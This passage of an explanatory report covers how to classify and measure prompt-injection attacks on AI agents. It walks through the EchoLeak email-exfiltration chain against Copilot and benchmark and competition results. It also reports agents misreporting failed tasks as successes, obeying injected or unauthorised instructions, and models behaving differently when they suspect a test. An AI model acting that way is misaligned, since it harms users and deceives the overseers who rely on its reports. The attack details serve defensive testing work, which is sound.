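| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or excessive permissions, and the orchestrator doesn't check | Vulnerability | The false claim is a fault for the orchestrator and a failure of the agent that made it |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Content on a screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent | External fault | The agent's reading of text that people can't see may be the vulnerability |
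| Session context contamination | Data from early in a session biases later reasoning | Error | If the context accurately records what a source claimed, the error begins only when the model relies on it |
| MCP and plugin abuse | Hostile tools exploit the trust that the protocol places in them | External fault | The misplaced trust is a vulnerability |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its prompt structure or its rules for seeking approval | Failure | It is a failure only if the specification keeps these details secret |

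Only disclosure is clearly something the agent does wrong. But it can also be a fault, because Microsoft's testers often used the disclosed details to plan a further attack.

A list of attacks and weaknesses is useful for people who test agents, and Microsoft recommends that red teams cover all seven categories. But such a list is a poor basis for counting incidents, because one attack can fall into several categories. Suppose an attacker takes over one of the invoice company's tool suppliers and rewrites a tool description to change the assistant's goal. That attack is a supply chain compromise, a case of plugin abuse and a goal hijacking, so a company that added up the incidents in each category would count it three times.

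OWASP's list also mixes different kinds of entries. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a summary for the financial industry, includes "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", "Memory & Context Poisoning" and "Unexpected Code Execution". The first is a group of vulnerabilities, the second is an attack or the error it leaves behind, and the third is usually a failure. OWASP calls its entries risks, a term broad enough to cover all three, but you can't tell from the number of incidents under each entry which stage of the chain needs repair.

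### A procedure with nine fields

An investigator can classify a failure by answering several questions separately instead of choosing a single category. *AgentLSD* (2026), a framework for testing AI security agents, already describes traps this way, with separate fields for the kind of deception, the channel through which the agent can perceive it, the target and the placement. It can then run the same challenge with and without the trap.

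For an incident, the investigator can fill in these nine fields:

1. *Entry channel.* Record where the hostile content reached the agent, such as an email, a web page or another agent's message.
2. *Mechanism.* Record how the content misled the agent. If it carried an instruction, use the six classes of PIAtlas. Otherwise, name the deception, such as a false fact, a forged tool result or a slanted selection of evidence.
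3. *Vulnerability.* List every internal weakness that the attack needed, including any missing check in the program around the model.
4. *First error.* Identify the earliest wrong part of the state, and cite the step or log line that contains it.
5. *Path.* List the plans, summaries, notes, agents and tool calls that carried the error to its outside effect.
6. *Violated property.* Choose confidentiality (someone learned what they had no right to know), integrity (someone improperly changed data or actions), availability (the service stopped) or safety (people or property came to harm). More than one can apply.
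7. *Severity.* Record how much harm resulted and to how many people. For a vulnerability nobody has exploited, estimate the possible harm and mark it as an estimate.
8. *Reversibility.* Record which effects someone can undo, how, and by when.
9. *Detection.* Record who or what noticed the problem, when, and what happened next.

The sixth field is the easiest place to start, because an investigator has to know what went wrong before tracing it back. If a check stopped the attack in time, the entry is "none", and the record describes a near miss. If one attack caused two failures, such as a leaked document and a false payment, each gets its own record with a shared incident number. Every entry needs supporting evidence, as in Wang and colleagues' episode record. Without evidence, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess.

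The mechanism needs its own field because resistance to one kind of deception may not carry over to another. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) compares false content with navigational traps, which lead an agent in loops regardless of what it believes. In more than 11,000 runs with five frontier agents, most agents entered the traps nearly every time and wasted half their steps there. The few that resisted false content were still trapped at high rates. A company that filed both under "environment attack" could fix one weakness and wrongly conclude that it had fixed both.

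The violated property can be hard to identify because writers define safety differently. Microsoft's taxonomy counts unequal quality of service to different users as a safety failure, while many engineers reserve the word for physical or catastrophic harm. *Trust No AI* (2024) avoids this problem by classifying prompt injections only under confidentiality, integrity and availability. An investigator who adds safety to these three properties should record its definition along with the label.

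Severity ratings often include information that belongs in separate fields. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* bases its severity ratings on the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and how detectable the problem is before harm occurs, and describes the ratings as illustrative and unvalidated. A combined rating can help a manager decide what to deal with first. But a company that records reversibility and detectability separately would count them twice, so the severity field should cover only the extent of the harm.

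Reversibility also depends more on the incident than on the industry. The same paper places managing financial accounts in a tier of "significant but recoverable" consequences. The company might recover a payment to account X if the bank acts within hours, but probably not after the fraudster has withdrawn the money.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. The security firm Aim reported a Copilot flaw called EchoLeak to Microsoft, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

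The email contained instructions that seemed to be addressed to the employee who received it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search could retrieve the email along with internal material. The model followed the instructions and put sensitive information into an external link in its reply. The employee's software loaded that link automatically when it displayed the reply, which sent the information to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based mainly on the discoverers' work, reports that Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June.

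| Field | Entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Entry channel | An email from outside the company |
| Mechanism | Instruction manipulation, with a false reason for not citing the email |
| Vulnerability | The model let outside text direct its use of internal data, and the checks on incoming text, links and outgoing requests had gaps |
| First error | The injection classifier treated the email as harmless |
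| Path | Mailbox, search results, context, Copilot's reply, the employee's software, the attacker's server |
| Violated property | Confidentiality; the sources disagree about integrity |
| Severity | Potentially any information in Copilot's context; official scores of 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10 |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall leaked information, though a company can replace leaked passwords |
| Detection | Outside researchers found the flaw; Microsoft knew of no use against customers |

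Several of these entries are open to dispute. According to Ravia, the classifier missed the email because its wording addressed a person and never mentioned an AI system. Reddy and Gujral write of "hidden instructions", which might suggest invisible text, so an investigator who had read only a summary could easily have recorded obfuscation.

Which error came first depends on whether one analyzes the whole system or only the model. The classifier is part of Copilot's harness, so its wrong output is the first error in the system's state. For the model alone, the first error comes later, when it treats the email's instructions as its own.

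Both official scores come from the same formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to the record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, they differ on two judgements. Microsoft, which assigned the 9.3, judged that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker gained a limited ability to alter data. The US National Vulnerability Database, which assigned the 7.5, accepted neither judgement. Accepting only the first would raise its score to 8.6, and accepting only the second would raise it to 8.2.

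Ravia goes further than either and describes a "complete compromise" of data integrity, although his account is mostly about theft. Three informed judges therefore rated the effect on integrity as none, low and complete. They may disagree partly about what counts as an alteration. The attacker changed Copilot's reply, but the account doesn't describe any change to the company's stored files.

The name "zero-click" can also be misleading, because the attack worked only if somebody at the company asked Copilot a question that brought up the email. Both official scores list the required user interaction as "none", which is reasonable because asking questions is the normal use of Copilot. But the email could not steal anything from an employee who never used Copilot.

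The absence of known victims is reassuring but doesn't prove that no attack took place, because the attack could keep Copilot from citing the email, and the employee might notice at most a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In ShadowLeak, the outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so a company's records of its employees' computers might not show it. An investigator filling in the detection field should therefore ask which logs could have recorded an attack before concluding that none took place.

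Separate fields also help to compare EchoLeak with earlier attacks. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which an attacker's prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production AI system. *Trust No AI* describes a flaw in the same product that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and ended with the theft of inbox data, but the user had to click a link. EchoLeak's novelty was that it needed no click, so the two records would have the same entry channel and violated property but different paths. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's account, likewise considers EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

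### EchoLeak under three published schemes

OWASP's announcement gives EchoLeak as an example of its first category, "Agent Goal Hijack". In *AI Agent Traps*, EchoLeak fits the data exfiltration subtype of behavioural control. The Decoder reports that, under behavioural control, Franklin described such a case, in which a single email made Copilot reveal its entire privileged context. In Microsoft's taxonomy, EchoLeak fits most naturally under cross-domain prompt injection, an existing failure mode that here leads to a loss of confidentiality.

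| Scheme | Label | What the label conveys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hostile content changed what the agent was trying to do | The email, the theft and the gaps in the outgoing checks |
| AI Agent Traps | Behavioural control, data exfiltration | Instructions made the agent send private data to an attacker | The email, and the weaknesses that let the data out |
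| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection | The instructions came from outside content | How they misled the model, and how the data left |

None of the three labels identifies the gaps in the outgoing checks, though closing those gaps would have stopped the theft even if the model had obeyed the email. The labels also omit severity, reversibility and detection, though their source documents may discuss them.

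The label "goal hijack" is also debatable, because Copilot could answer the employee's question and leak information in the same reply. It would then have kept its original goal, and the theft would be a hidden extra action. EchoLeak could also fit Microsoft's similarly named category for instructions that silently redirect an agent's final goal. A coder who takes "goal" to mean the user's task would probably reject both labels, while one who takes it to mean whatever the agent is trying to achieve at the moment would accept them.

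Specialists who classified EchoLeak under OWASP's older list, which covers applications built on language models, also disagreed. Ravia names categories 1, 2 and 4, and considers category 1, prompt injection, the best fit. Reddy and Gujral classify each step separately and use categories 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9. Some of the difference may come from the edition of the list. Reddy and Gujral use the 2023 edition, in which category 2 is insecure output handling. Ravia doesn't name his edition, and in the 2025 edition category 2 is the disclosure of sensitive information. Two databases that recorded only the category number could therefore use the same number for different kinds of failure.

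Even the official weakness type for a single vulnerability has changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the vulnerability as command injection (CWE-77), but the later GCVE record lists it under the broader category of injection (CWE-74).

### One common scheme or several

A common scheme would let companies combine their records. One company may see so few attacks that each looks like an isolated accident, but a hundred companies using the same labels might discover that they share a weakness. Common labels would also make it easier to compare test results with real incidents. Microsoft intended its first edition as a shared vocabulary, which would help avoid conflicting labels like those given to EchoLeak.

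People classify failures for different purposes. A tester needs a list of attacks to try, a developer needs to know which component to repair, and a manager needs to know what the company lost. Shah and colleagues' category of mismatched data formats is useful to the developer but of almost no use to the manager. Damianakis and Psounis compared the categories of 44 earlier schemes with PIAtlas and found that nearly half of those categories concerned something other than how an attacker constructs the text. Merging all these schemes into one list would put causes beside effects, and many incidents would fit several entries.

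Any single list would also need frequent revision. Microsoft added its seven categories after fourteen months, partly because agents that operate graphical interfaces had entered production. Software connected with MCP had 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025. After such a revision, a rise in goal hijacking might only mean that investigators now use that label for attacks they previously classified differently.

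Ravia argues for finer categories because they help engineers develop defences. "Buffer overflow" correctly describes a large family of software flaws, but engineers needed the narrower idea of a stack overflow to develop a specific defence against it. He proposes "LLM scope violation" for cases like EchoLeak, in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Aim sold a safeguard against scope violations, so it had a commercial interest in the term. The term is still more informative than "prompt injection" because it suggests a particular repair, which is to stop external text from directing how a company's internal data is used.

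It is probably best for all groups to record the same fields and keep their own categories. An investigator who has filled in the nine fields can usually work out the OWASP, Microsoft or DeepMind label from them. The fields can't be worked out from the label, since "Agent Goal Hijack" doesn't record whether the attack came by email or what the company lost. Each label should include the edition of the scheme, so that later renumbering doesn't change the meaning of old records.

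This takes more work than choosing a label from a list, and some companies won't have the logs to identify the first error or the path. It also doesn't guarantee agreement, as the three verdicts on EchoLeak's integrity show. Before relying on its counts, a company could ask two investigators to label the same thirty incidents independently. It can then calculate kappa for the fields with fixed choices and, for the first error, check how often both cite the same log line. Where they often disagree, the company should rewrite the definition and try again, as Shah's annotators did when their first kappa was 0.32.

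## Measuring how often an agent fails under attack

The company can't tell from its incident records how often its assistant would fall for an altered invoice, because nobody reports the ones it ignores. To estimate that rate, the company has to attack a copy of the assistant and count how often the attacks succeed.

### Designing the test

The copy needs a simulated mailbox, register and bank, so that no real money moves. It should use the same model and harness as the working assistant, because changing either can change the result.

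The testers should write down the specification before the first run. They have to decide, for example, whether the assistant may hold an invoice with unfamiliar bank details. If they decide after seeing the results, they will be tempted to choose the answer that makes the assistant look better.

Testers must also decide what the attacker can change, what he knows and what he wants. The fraudster can write the text of an invoice but can't edit the register of approvals. How much he knows about the assistant is harder to settle. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which attackers could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. An outsider would first have to find these things out, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper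 bound for single-turn attacks. The attacker's goal should be something anyone can check, such as money arriving in account X. The plan should also state how many attempts he gets and whether he may revise his text between them.

Each attacked run needs a matching run with the same model, task and settings but a genuine invoice, as in Yu and colleagues' paired runs. Comparing the two separates the effect of the attack from the assistant's ordinary mistakes. Both versions need to be run many times.

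The testers should then check the simulated bank's records, because the assistant's own report is unreliable. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps. Agents that failed their task still claimed success in their final message 81% of the time on average, and 88% when the environment contained four added hazards. Lia and Dipta also checked that an agent that did nothing would fail every task. This check is necessary because, according to an audit, another benchmark counted empty responses as successes.

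### Success, usefulness and severity

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility without attack is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes correctly in the clean runs, and utility under attack is the same share in the attacked runs. A report needs all three figures. An assistant that never pays anyone has an attack success rate of zero, but its utility is also zero. Utility can also be high when the assistant pays the fraudster as well as the supplier.

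The attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, people could try an attack, read the agent's response, and decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 13 models, at 0.5% of attempts, yet participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios (35.1%).

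None of these figures measures severity. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a test of five attacks by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but one only made the agent send a harmless email, while another made it steal the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. This second attack succeeded less often than most but would have done far more harm.

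An average success rate can be misleading. Suppose one attack makes the assistant send a pointless email, which costs $10, in 50% of attempts, and another makes it misdirect $100,000 in 1% of attempts. The average success rate is 25.5%, nearly all of it from the first attack, but the expected loss per attempt is $5 for the first attack and $1,000 for the second. The company should therefore report a separate success rate for each attacker goal, along with the harm the attack would do if it succeeded.

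### What a 3% success rate can hide

Suppose the testers attack the assistant in 1,000 runs and use the logs to follow each attack through three stages.

| Stage | Runs | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| The testers plant the altered invoice | 1,000 | |
| The assistant reads it | 400 | 40% |
| The assistant adopts the false bank details | 120 | 30% |
| The assistant pays the fraudster | 30 | 25% |

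The attack success rate is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 3%. But in 600 of the runs the assistant never opened the invoice, so those runs provide no evidence that it can resist the attack. Among the runs where it opened the invoice, the rate was 7.5%. If the company later tells the assistant to open every attachment, the overall rate could rise from 3% to 7.5% with no change in the model or the attack.

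The 3% also leaves out 90 runs in which the assistant adopted the false details but didn't pay. A check may have blocked the payment, or the run may have ended first. If the assistant saved the details in its notes, some of those runs could lead to a payment next month.

Attacks could succeed just as often against a different assistant for other reasons. Suppose it reads the invoice in all 1,000 runs, adopts the false details in 40 and pays in 30. It adopts the false details much less often than the first assistant, but when it does, it pays 75% of the time instead of 25%. The company should give this assistant a stronger check before payment, but it would gain more from helping the first one question the invoice.

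The second stage is the hardest to measure, because the testers can't observe whether the model is treating the false account number as true. They can look for the number in a written plan, a note or a requested payment, but the model may rely on it before writing it down.

Lia and Dipta measured how often agents read a planted instruction separately from how often they followed it. In runs with all four of their hazards, agents read the instruction 56.0% of the time on average. They followed it in 10.2% of all these runs, but in 19.5% of the runs where they had read it. More capable agents tended to come across more of the hazards, so they might fall for more attacks even if they were no easier to mislead. Rubey and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating attack success only from runs in which the agent had received the injection.

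### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For a fraudster with a 2% chance per invoice, 50 invoices give 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

This formula can be badly wrong because real attempts are rarely independent. The 2% may, for example, be an average over very different situations. Suppose one of the company's ten payment procedures fails in 20% of attempts and the other nine never fail. The average is 2%, but after 50 attempts on each procedure, the attacker has almost certainly beaten the weak one and none of the others. He has succeeded on about 10% of the procedures, not the 64% the formula gives.

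Results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the measured rates.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the risk at a hundred. It also overestimates the success of CAISI's five attacks. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

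An attacker may also learn from each failure, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. In the competition, participants found a text that described the agent's situation as a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. After such a discovery, the next attempt is much more likely to succeed than the average attempt. The company should therefore let the attacker revise his text between attempts and measure the success rate after ten or fifty attempts directly, rather than calculate it from the rate for a single attempt.

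Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If it were 3%, the chance of no successes in 100 independent trials would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. By the usual 95% standard, 100 failed attacks therefore rule out rates above about 3%. For *n* trials without a success, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so the company would need about 3,000 trials to rule out a rate above 0.1%. Those trials would also have to resemble the attacks it expects and differ from one another, because a hundred copies of one invoice provide much less information than a hundred different invoices.

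### AgentDojo and its limits

InjecAgent was an early benchmark for indirect injection, with 1,054 test cases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reports that 30 agents were tested on it, and that about a quarter of the attacks succeeded against one running GPT-4. The success rate was higher when the attacker reinforced the injected instruction.

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024, has been more widely used. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank, and gives the agent tools for each. Each test case combines an ordinary user task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's task, such as sending money to the attacker. The attacker's instruction is in data that the agent may read during the user's task, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases.

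This design makes it easy to compare models, but only against the attacks in the benchmark. CAISI demonstrated this limitation using an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time. The strongest standard attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks, and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases in that test, and the new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three settings.

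The model was the same in both tests, so the increase from 11% to 81% came from the new attacks. These rates no longer describe current models, but they show that a model that failed rarely against familiar attacks can still fail often against new ones.

CAISI also had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios. It found that the benchmark left out some serious kinds of harm, so it added tasks in which the attacker runs a program on the user's computer, steals large amounts of data, or sends phishing emails to the people the user is meeting. AgentDojo makes only one attempt with each attack, and it doesn't test whether the agent hides the attack from the user. Its templates also omit some mechanisms in PIAtlas. AgentDojo measures whether an agent takes on the attacker's task, so it can't measure the simplest version of the invoice fraud, where the assistant keeps to the manager's task but uses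 a false account number.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already scored so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI trained a model to find new attacks automatically.

### Public competitions

Competitions avoid relying on familiar attacks by paying many people to invent new ones. Gray Swan ran a large competition in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. All the models broke the rules repeatedly, and every scenario had at least one successful attack.

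Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants typed into the chat. The difference was larger for forbidden actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. The scenarios varied, so the channel may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that testing only through the chat window would miss most of the risk to an agent that reads other people's documents.

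The paper reports an overall attack success rate of 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The paper divides successes by user sessions, and a session could presumably contain several attempts.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in nearly every scenario. The attacks had already worked against at least one model, so these rates are higher than those for new attacks.

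The later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, tested only indirect injection, and an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to count. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools through text were the most vulnerable (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that the models differed sharply and that the more capable ones were not always safer. Capability had a weak negative correlation with attack success (−0.31), which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

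Attacks that beat strong models usually worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A company that collects attacks by testing a weak model will therefore overestimate how safe a strong one is.

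Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off to make the comparison fairer, but few companies would choose an agent's settings for that reason. The settings can affect the result. When the organisers replayed attacks against Moonshot's Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off. Attackers also chose which models and scenarios to spend time on, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

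### Mistakes by automated judges

Organisers rely on automated judges because there are hundreds of thousands of attempts, too many for people to read. In the later competition, a program checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the language model. A reply passed if its scores exceeded 7. The organisers took this threshold from earlier competitions and didn't test it on this one's data.

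The second judge roughly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's official rate. According to the program alone, the model performed the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases also passed the check on the reply, leaving 8.5%. If the invoice assistant pays the fraudster and mentions the payment in its report, the attack might not count as a success by this standard. The company would still have lost the money, though it would have a better chance of recovering it.

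Judges can also make mistakes. In the 2025 competition, participants could appeal the automated judge's decisions to human experts. They would probably appeal if it wrongly rejected an attack but had no reason to if it wrongly accepted one, so the appeals mostly corrected wrongful rejections.

False alarms do the most damage when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack truly succeeds in 1% of runs, and a judge recognises 95% of the successes but also wrongly flags 2% of the failures. The measured rate is

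0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.029,

or nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged runs are false alarms. A judge that is right about 98% of the time is therefore not accurate enough to measure a 1% success rate, unless people review the runs it flags. Nakibly and Babo met this problem on GitHub, where nearly all the items that a language model had labelled as attacks were false alarms.

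Lia and Dipta avoided it by using programs that read the apps' databases and the log of tool calls. In a test on 21 runs with known outcomes, the programs judged every run correctly. If a judge's mistakes were random, 21 correct results would not show that it is accurate, since a judge with a 13% error rate could still get them all right. But programs with fixed rules are easier to inspect, and the verdicts of two language models that read whole runs matched at least 95% of the programs' decisions. Before trusting its own figures, the invoice company could have a person check every run its judge counts as a successful attack and a random sample of the rest.

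### Rates for current models

Developers and independent testers now report much lower attack success rates for the best models, but their tests use different attackers, numbers of attempts and safeguards. According to VentureBeat's comparison of what developers disclosed in early 2026, Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card, which reports test results, for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card's results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and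 1,130 attacks and replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly saturated.

In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with results for newer models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The table compares these and other recent figures.

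| Model | Attack success | Attempts | Attacker or test | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2%; 2.0% | 1; 15 | Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's system card | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 20.0% | 15 | The same benchmark and system card | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser agent | 31% | Unclear | Anthropic's browser test | None active |
| Claude Opus 5, browser agent | 0% | 129 scenarios | Anthropic's browser test | Anthropic's own software; details unclear |
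| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | 2.87% | Unclear | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 2.3% | 15 | Gray Swan's tracker | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, December 2026 | 2.5% | 15 | Gray Swan's tracker | Unclear |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, December 2026 | 94.3% | 15 | Gray Swan's tracker | Unclear |

The two figures from July are the easiest to compare, because the models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. They support the claim that Opus 5 was much harder to mislead with those attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic helped develop the benchmark. After the earlier competition, the organisers also gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, so that it could improve those models. If a benchmark uses similar attacks, a new model may do well partly because its developer trained it against them.

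Opus 5's 2.0% and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% don't show which model is safer, even though both cover 15 attempts and Gray Swan supplied both tests. iAfrica reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on the tracker, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. If the tracker included Opus 5, it must have scored above 2.5% there, so the attacks or settings must have differed from those in July.

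The two browser results are also hard to compare. VentureBeat, drawing on the Opus 4.8 system card, gives an attack success rate of 31% before the safeguards engaged. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successes in 129 scenarios for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. Some of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the new model. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a success rate of about 2.3%.

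The GPT-6 Sol figure needs more caution because it comes from a secondhand account of OpenAI's own test. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's score, and the 2.87% in the table is 100% minus that score. Readers also can't rank the result against a rate within 15 attempts without knowing how many attempts OpenAI's attackers had.

People can also drop a figure's conditions when they repeat it. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the tracker's 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon without mentioning the 15 attacks. A reader would probably take 2.3% as the success rate of a single attack, but that rate would be only about 0.16% if the attacks were independent.

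Other published percentages measure something else entirely:

- Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) has a headline claiming that only 11% of agents "survive" a hostile document. The assessment behind it rated 100 agents on their exposure, permissions and controls, and 11% fell into the best-defended group. The 11% is not the result of attacking them with a document.
- A study by Cisco tested 15 models in conversation, without an agent's tools. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that success against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for longer conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. The order of the models also changed, so a ranking from single messages may not apply to an attacker who can continue the conversation.

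Security vendors report much higher rates than developers do. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight models on 147 hostile scenarios from office work, and every model failed most of them. PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach*, which tests long business tasks, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. This conflicts with the tracker's 2.5% for the same model, unless PromptArmor made the claim before the tracker appeared. Vendors have a commercial reason to find failures, and developers have a reason to report few. But long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong, so both sets of figures could be accurate for the conditions tested.

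Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured attack success rate will be lower than the rate in real use, and more trials of the same kind won't correct the error.

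### Attacks combined with other problems

Most tests add one attack to an environment in which everything else works. The invoice assistant might receive an altered invoice on the same day that the payment tool fails and a colleague asks for a change to the payments. Lia and Dipta's study, from September 2026, measured such combinations. They took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, and added up to four hazards:

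- *Authority.* Someone who didn't set the task asks the agent to change it. For example, a friend asks for a different password from the one the user chose.
- *Injection.* A record that the agent has to read contains an instruction to do something unrelated to the task.
- *Boundary.* Text that the agent reads asks it to change something in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- *Fault.* A tool returns an error without saying whether the agent's change took effect, so repeating the call may carry out the action twice.

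Each task had a clean version, a separate version for each suitable hazard, and a version with all of those hazards together. The user's request and the correct result were the same in every version. Thirteen models ran each version four times and three others ran each version once, for a total of 202,290 runs.

| Environment | Average share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No hazard | 69.5% |
| Injection only | 62.8% |
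| Fault only | 56.6% |
| Boundary only | 53.6% |
| Authority only | 37.7% |
| All suitable hazards | 31.3% |

Agents followed the injected instruction in 11.1% of runs with injection alone, and obeyed the unauthorised request in 43.1% of runs with authority alone. They seem to have learned to be somewhat suspicious of instructions hidden in records, but often accept an ordinary request from someone the user knows. The authority hazard doesn't require an attacker, but a fraudster could create it by writing as a colleague.

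The four losses add up to 67.3 percentage points when measured separately, but all the hazards together reduced the completion rate by only 38.2 points. The hazards often caused failures on the same tasks, and each failed task counts only once in the combined result. Fixing one weakness may therefore raise the combined completion rate by less than the loss measured for that weakness alone, because another hazard could still make the agent fail the task.

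Combining the hazards also exposed failures that separate tests had missed. Lia and Dipta compared each failure in a combined run with the runs that had only one of its hazards. They found that 18.9% of the failures appeared in none of these single-hazard runs, 60.0% appeared in exactly one, and 21.1% appeared in more than one.

Interactions between hazards may have caused less than 18.9% of the failures. Lia and Dipta call the figure an upper bound because they couldn't always observe the outcome directly. Chance could also account for part of it. If an agent followed injections at random in 10% of runs, 90% of its injection failures in combined runs would have no match in the corresponding single-hazard run, even if the other hazards had no effect. Repeating each version many times would help separate interactions from chance.

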